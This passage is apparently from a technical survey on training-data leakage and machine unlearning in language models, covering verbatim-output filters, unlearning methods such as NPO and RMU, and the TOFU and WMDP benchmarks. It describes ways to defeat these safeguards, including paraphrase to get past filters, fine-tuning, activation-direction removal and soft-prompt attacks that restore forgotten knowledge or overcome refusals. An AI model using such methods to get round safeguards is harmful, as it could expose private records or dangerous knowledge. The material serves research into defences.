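User-level privacy suits a keyboard app or an email service, where each text belongs to an account. Web pages usually aren't linked to accounts. Even with accounts, the guarantee protects the person who wrote a text, but a person's secrets often appear in what other people write. A patient's diagnosis may be in messages from her doctor, her sister and her employer, who count as three different users.

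### Blocking copied output

A filter can stop a model from reproducing training text word for word, even if the model has memorised it. One kind checks each finished reply and rejects it if it contains a long match with the training text. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar option in 2022 that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with public code.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter that works as the model writes. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

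Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would be far too slow, so the researchers stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. The filter for the 800-gigabyte Pile held only sequences that occurred at least ten times, so text that appeared once would still get through. It took up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas a filter holding every sequence would have needed 40.5 gigabytes.

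A filter that blocks exact matches with the training data will block common phrases if the matched sequence is short, and let substantial copying through if it is long. No length solves the main problem, which is that the filter misses near-exact copies. Changing one token in every ten gets past a ten-token filter and leaves 90% of the passage intact.

Models produced such near-copies even when nobody was trying to evade the filter. Copilot's suggestions contained memorized code with small errors, different capitalisation or altered spacing, any of which could prevent a match. Users could also easily evade the filter by asking for a superficial change of style. In one case, Copilot reproduced a well-known video game function with its variable names in French. Ippolito and colleagues therefore say that such filters give a "false sense of privacy". A developer who counts exact matches after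 installing one will find none and may wrongly conclude that the leakage has stopped.

Their own filter made output much less similar to the training data, and they consider blocking exact copies necessary but not sufficient. A filter that also blocked inexact copies would catch more, but it would need a definition of copying that covers a paraphrased medical record without covering every news report of the same sports match.

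Evidence from newer commercial systems is also mixed. In fine-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues, output filters lowered some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but the model still reproduced long passages of several books. *Extracting books from production language models* tested four commercial systems with safeguards and recovered most of a novel from three of them. Outsiders can't tell whether a filter missed the text, had no record of that book or was not in use. Whatever the reason, the existence of safeguards is poor evidence that a service won't reproduce its training data.

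### Does protection against one attack weaken protection against the other?

Training image classifiers for robustness can make privacy worse. Song, Shokri and Mittal reported in 2019 that membership tests worked better on adversarially trained classifiers than on ordinary ones. This is probably because adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer for many slightly altered versions of each training picture, which gives each picture more influence on the trained classifier.

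The finding may not apply to language models. Their adversarial training usually uses a small set of harmful requests and refusals, many written by the developer or by another model. Revealing that one of these examples was in the training data would rarely harm anyone, unless it came from a real conversation.

A greater concern is how further training affects the leakage of text the model saw earlier. The email experiments by Borkar and colleagues show that ordinary fine-tuning can make older personal data extractable, but they did not test safety fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, revealed much less of the books after its assistant training, until someone fine-tuned it again. Neither experiment isolates the effect of training a model to resist jailbreaks.

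Differential privacy could weaken safety training. If a privately trained model needs to see a fact several times to learn it, it may also need many examples of a rare kind of harmful request before it learns to refuse. A developer can avoid this by pretraining with differential privacy and then doing ordinary safety fine-tuning on data that contains nothing private. The guarantee for the pretraining data still holds, because later training that doesn't reuse that data can't weaken it (the post-processing property).

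An output filter meant to prevent leakage can itself reveal what was in the training data. If a service blocks only text from its training data, a user could get the model to repeat a passage and see whether the reply is blocked. If it is, the passage was probably in the training data. This test may be more informative than the model's own probabilities, which usually allow little better than a guess about whether a passage was included.

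## Can a trained model be made to forget?

A developer may discover only after training that a model has memorized someone's medical records, or that it can provide dangerous information about viruses. The developer could retrain the model without the relevant documents, but that could cost as much as the original training. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result more cheaply by changing the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers have proposed it for both private records and dangerous knowledge. It could therefore help against leakage and also against jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that gets past a refusal still can't extract information the model doesn't have.

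### What counts as forgetting

Call the training data D, the part to forget F (the forget set), the training procedure A and the unlearning procedure U. The exact goal is

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F),

where ≈ means that nobody can tell the unlearned model from one retrained without F. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe this as the gold standard in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

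Some procedures guarantee this goal, exactly or approximately, but only if the developer plans for later deletions when first training the model. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, consider these procedures impractical for language models that have already trained on the data.

Most researchers therefore aim for a weaker goal, which is that the model stops answering questions about the forget set but still answers questions about a retain set, a sample of what it should keep. Łucki and colleagues use a stricter standard for dangerous knowledge. They count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover much of the knowledge without changing the weights, or by training the model on largely unrelated data. This standard doesn't require a retrained model for comparison, which helps when nobody can list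 every document the knowledge came from.

### How unlearning methods work

Most methods adjust the weights to minimize

(average of L_forget over the forget set) + λ × (average of L_retain over the retain set),

where λ sets how much weight to give to preserving other abilities. The simplest choice for L_forget is log P(x), the opposite of the pretraining loss, so that training makes the text x less likely. This is gradient ascent. Because log P(x) has no lower limit, training can keep pushing it down long after the model has stopped producing the text, which can damage the rest of the model.

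Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by using

L_forget = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), with r = P(x) / P₀(x),

where P₀ is the original model's probability and β is a constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The multiplier starts at 1, and with β = 1 it is only about 0.02 once the text has become 100 times less likely, so training nearly stops.

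Other methods target the model's activations instead of its output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) uses

L_forget = Σₜ ‖h(t) − c × u‖²,

where h(t) is the activation for token t, u is a random direction and c is a constant. After this training, a text about dangerous biology puts the model into a meaningless internal state, and it tends to write gibberish. Circuit breakers work similarly, but they push the activations away from their original direction instead of towards a random one.

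### What the standard tests measure

TOFU, a common test of whether a model can forget private information, consists of profiles of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the profiles and then try to make it forget some of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute that researchers can train another copy without the profiles to be forgotten and compare the two models.

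The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions cover information related to weapons and attacks without being seriously dangerous themselves. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Researchers count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the test can detect knowledge even in a model that would refuse to answer. Another test, MMLU, covers 57 subjects and shows whether unlearning has damaged general knowledge.

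A WMDP score can overstate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. A model that rises from 30% to 45% under attack may therefore have regained some test-taking habits, but a rise to 60% is hard to explain without knowledge of biology.

### Bringing the knowledge back

Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning is more robust than refusal training. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with downloadable weights: one trained with RMU, one with NPO, and one trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

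| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction from each layer's activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| A prompt from an adapted gradient-guided search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples that don't contain the answers can't have taught the model dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. Removing a direction restored everything that RMU had seemed to erase, without changing any weights. The same kind of intervention also switches off refusals.

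Earlier researchers had reported that gradient-guided prompts didn't work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues made them work by adapting the search to the way RMU disrupts the model. NPO held up somewhat better than the other two methods, but it reduced the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

These attacks require the weights, and RMU's developers claimed protection only against people who can't get them. Some of the attacks also used the original model for comparison, and an attacker who had that model wouldn't need to repair the unlearned one. The results are therefore better evidence of what the weights contain than of what a chatbot's users could obtain. The successful prompts only partly repaired the RMU model, which answered multiple-choice questions well but was often wrong and overconfident in conversation.

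### One attack on refusals and unlearning

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used one method to attack both safety alignment and unlearning. A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An attacker with the model's weights can adjust these numbers directly, without finding words that correspond to them. This makes an attack much easier to find, for the same reason that adversarial images are easier to find than adversarial text. Schwinn and colleagues searched for embeddings that made the model begin its reply agreeably. This opening did not contain the forgotten answer, so a correct answer had to come from the model.

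One set of embeddings, optimized on a quarter of a collection of harmful requests, overcame refusals on 93.6% of the rest. A fine-tuning attack succeeded on 88.8% and needed four times as much memory.

They then attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The ordinary Llama 2 answered 19 of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned version answered two. The best embedding attack raised this to 17. But a question counted as answered under attack if any of several replies was correct, whereas the ordinary model had only one try. The comparison therefore shows that much of the knowledge remained, but not that nearly all of it did.

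On TOFU, the attack raised the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that increase may come from drawing many replies and keeping the best.

### Why one answer is not enough

Most tests of unlearning check only the answer a model gives when it picks the most likely token at every step. As with extraction, such a test can miss an answer that repeated sampling would reveal, because unlearning may make the correct answer less likely than a wrong one without making it rare.

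Scholten and colleagues found this problem in the model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. Its most likely answers suggested that it had, but when they sampled repeatedly, they could not rule out a leakage probability above 10% for 38% of the questions. They propose reporting an upper limit on the probability that the next answer will leak the information. If n samples contain no leak, the limit is

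1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The limit applies to one prompt only, so a tester has to start again for each new wording.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can still give an answer it was trained to forget. Unlearning makes the first revealing token unlikely, but if the model happens to sample it, the remaining tokens follow with high confidence. This resembles shallow alignment, where a model that has started a harmful reply tends to continue it.

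Several unlearning methods were tested on TOFU with a small Llama model. The table gives the average probability that at least one answer is correct.

| Model | One sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with reduced randomness | 24.6% | 76.4% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The fourth row shows Scholten and colleagues' remedy, which trains the model to vary its answers less on the forgotten subject. It reduced leakage in their own tests but did slightly worse than plain NPO here.

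The most informative comparison is with the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten profiles but still answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once, presumably by guessing. Most of NPO's 74.5% therefore may not be leakage, and the gap of about 12 percentage points is a better estimate of what unlearning failed to remove.

RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds the most revealing ones to the forget set and trains again. Its score of 4.1% is far below what a model with no information about the answers would get, so the model must still have some information that lets it avoid the correct answers so consistently. If a question has only a few plausible answers, an attacker might find the right one by noticing which answer never appears. RULE may be good at preventing disclosure, but it doesn't meet the exact goal.

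A low score can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model. On the WMDP biology questions, the model unlearned with NPO leaked nothing in any of the sampled answers because they were gibberish.

### Newer methods

Researchers have since tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the weakness to the directions in which activations vary most. Many texts share these directions, and the usual methods mostly change the model along them. Fine-tuning on almost any related text then pushes the activations back. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction k is roughly

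1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore ignore the high-variance directions when they compute the unlearning loss, so that most of the change happens elsewhere.

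To test this, they unlearned a set of cybersecurity facts from Llama 3.1 8B, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. The original model scored 57.6%. Ordinary RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, but the attack brought it back to 54.6%. With the best combination of methods, the attack raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and general knowledge was almost unaffected. That result depended not only on their technique but also on a different unlearning loss and another recent technique, which removes the shared directions from the gradients. Adding their technique to RMU alone barely helped, and the model scored 53.9% after the attack.

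Another approach prepares the model for an attacker's changes to the weights:

min over θ of [ max over small δ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ × L_retain(θ) ].

Here δ is the change to the weights that best restores the forgotten content, and training looks for weights θ that keep the content forgotten even after that change. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a version of NPO trained this way matched tamper-resistant training, which requires much more computation. This is only modest reassurance, since adaptive attacks have broken tamper-resistant training.

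Unlearned content can also come back without an attacker. Many users store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and the rounding can undo the small changes that unlearning made. *KUDA* (2026) reports a method that withstands this rounding and two other recovery tests. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes repeated failures in which rephrasing a question, translating it or adding a jailbreak brought back forgotten information. The favourable results for the newer methods come from their developers, so the methods need outside tests with adaptive attacks. Bakman and colleagues proved that tests that only query a model can't show how it will behave after its next update, so such tests can't settle whether a method works.

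### Never learning the content

Filtering unwanted knowledge out of the training data can avoid the need to make a model forget it later. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study led by researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by removing documents about dangerous biology before training. A program first accepted every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small language model then examined the rest and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

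The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the second check and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. To keep the models from using clues such as the length of an option, the researchers excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test that scored each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general abilities showed no clear decline.

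The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material when fine-tuned on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly disabled circuit breakers, did not bring back any dangerous knowledge. The filtered models recovered slowly, as one would expect if the knowledge is absent, whereas ten examples were enough to undo RMU.

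Yet 10,000 steps is not a high barrier in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two specialized processors, and an attacker could continue for longer at little extra cost. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

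Filtering doesn't help if someone supplies the information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when each question came with a paper's abstract. A model that can search the web might find such a passage, although a person searching the web could too. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences stopped attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

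The study tested small models without chat training on multiple-choice questions, so its results may not apply to larger systems. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic or generally harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a detailed scientific fact depends on a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without any specialist knowledge.

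To protect privacy by filtering, a developer must know before training what to remove. People who ask a company to delete their data have often learned only after training that the company used it. Deduplication and differential privacy reduce the risk of leakage without requiring the developer to identify each secret, but they don't remove a specific record from a model that has already been trained.

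### What a model can work out from the rest

Even perfect unlearning might not prevent a model from giving the answer it was meant to forget. Exact unlearning is defined by the data a model trained on, but the danger usually comes from what the model's outputs reveal. A model retrained without a document may still infer its contents from the remaining documents.

In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a news article reported that a Polish bus route to the town of Hel would change its number from 666 to 669. A model retrained without the article still produced 669 in one of 64 answers, probably by guessing a nearby number. So no unlearning method could both match the retrained model and never produce 669.

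A lucky guess poses little privacy risk, since the person asking usually can't tell which of 64 answers is true. But someone who can check the answers another way could still identify the true one, and several ordinary facts about a person may together imply one they wanted to hide.

The argument is stronger for dangerous knowledge. The developer deliberately keeps general biology, chemistry and programming in the retain set, and a capable model might combine them to reconstruct what was removed. An attacker can check some answers by trying them, for example by running code. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are evidence that small models can't easily reconstruct specialist facts in this way, but this may not hold for much larger models that can reason at length. For those models, the developer would also have to restrict what the model does with the knowledge that was rightly kept.
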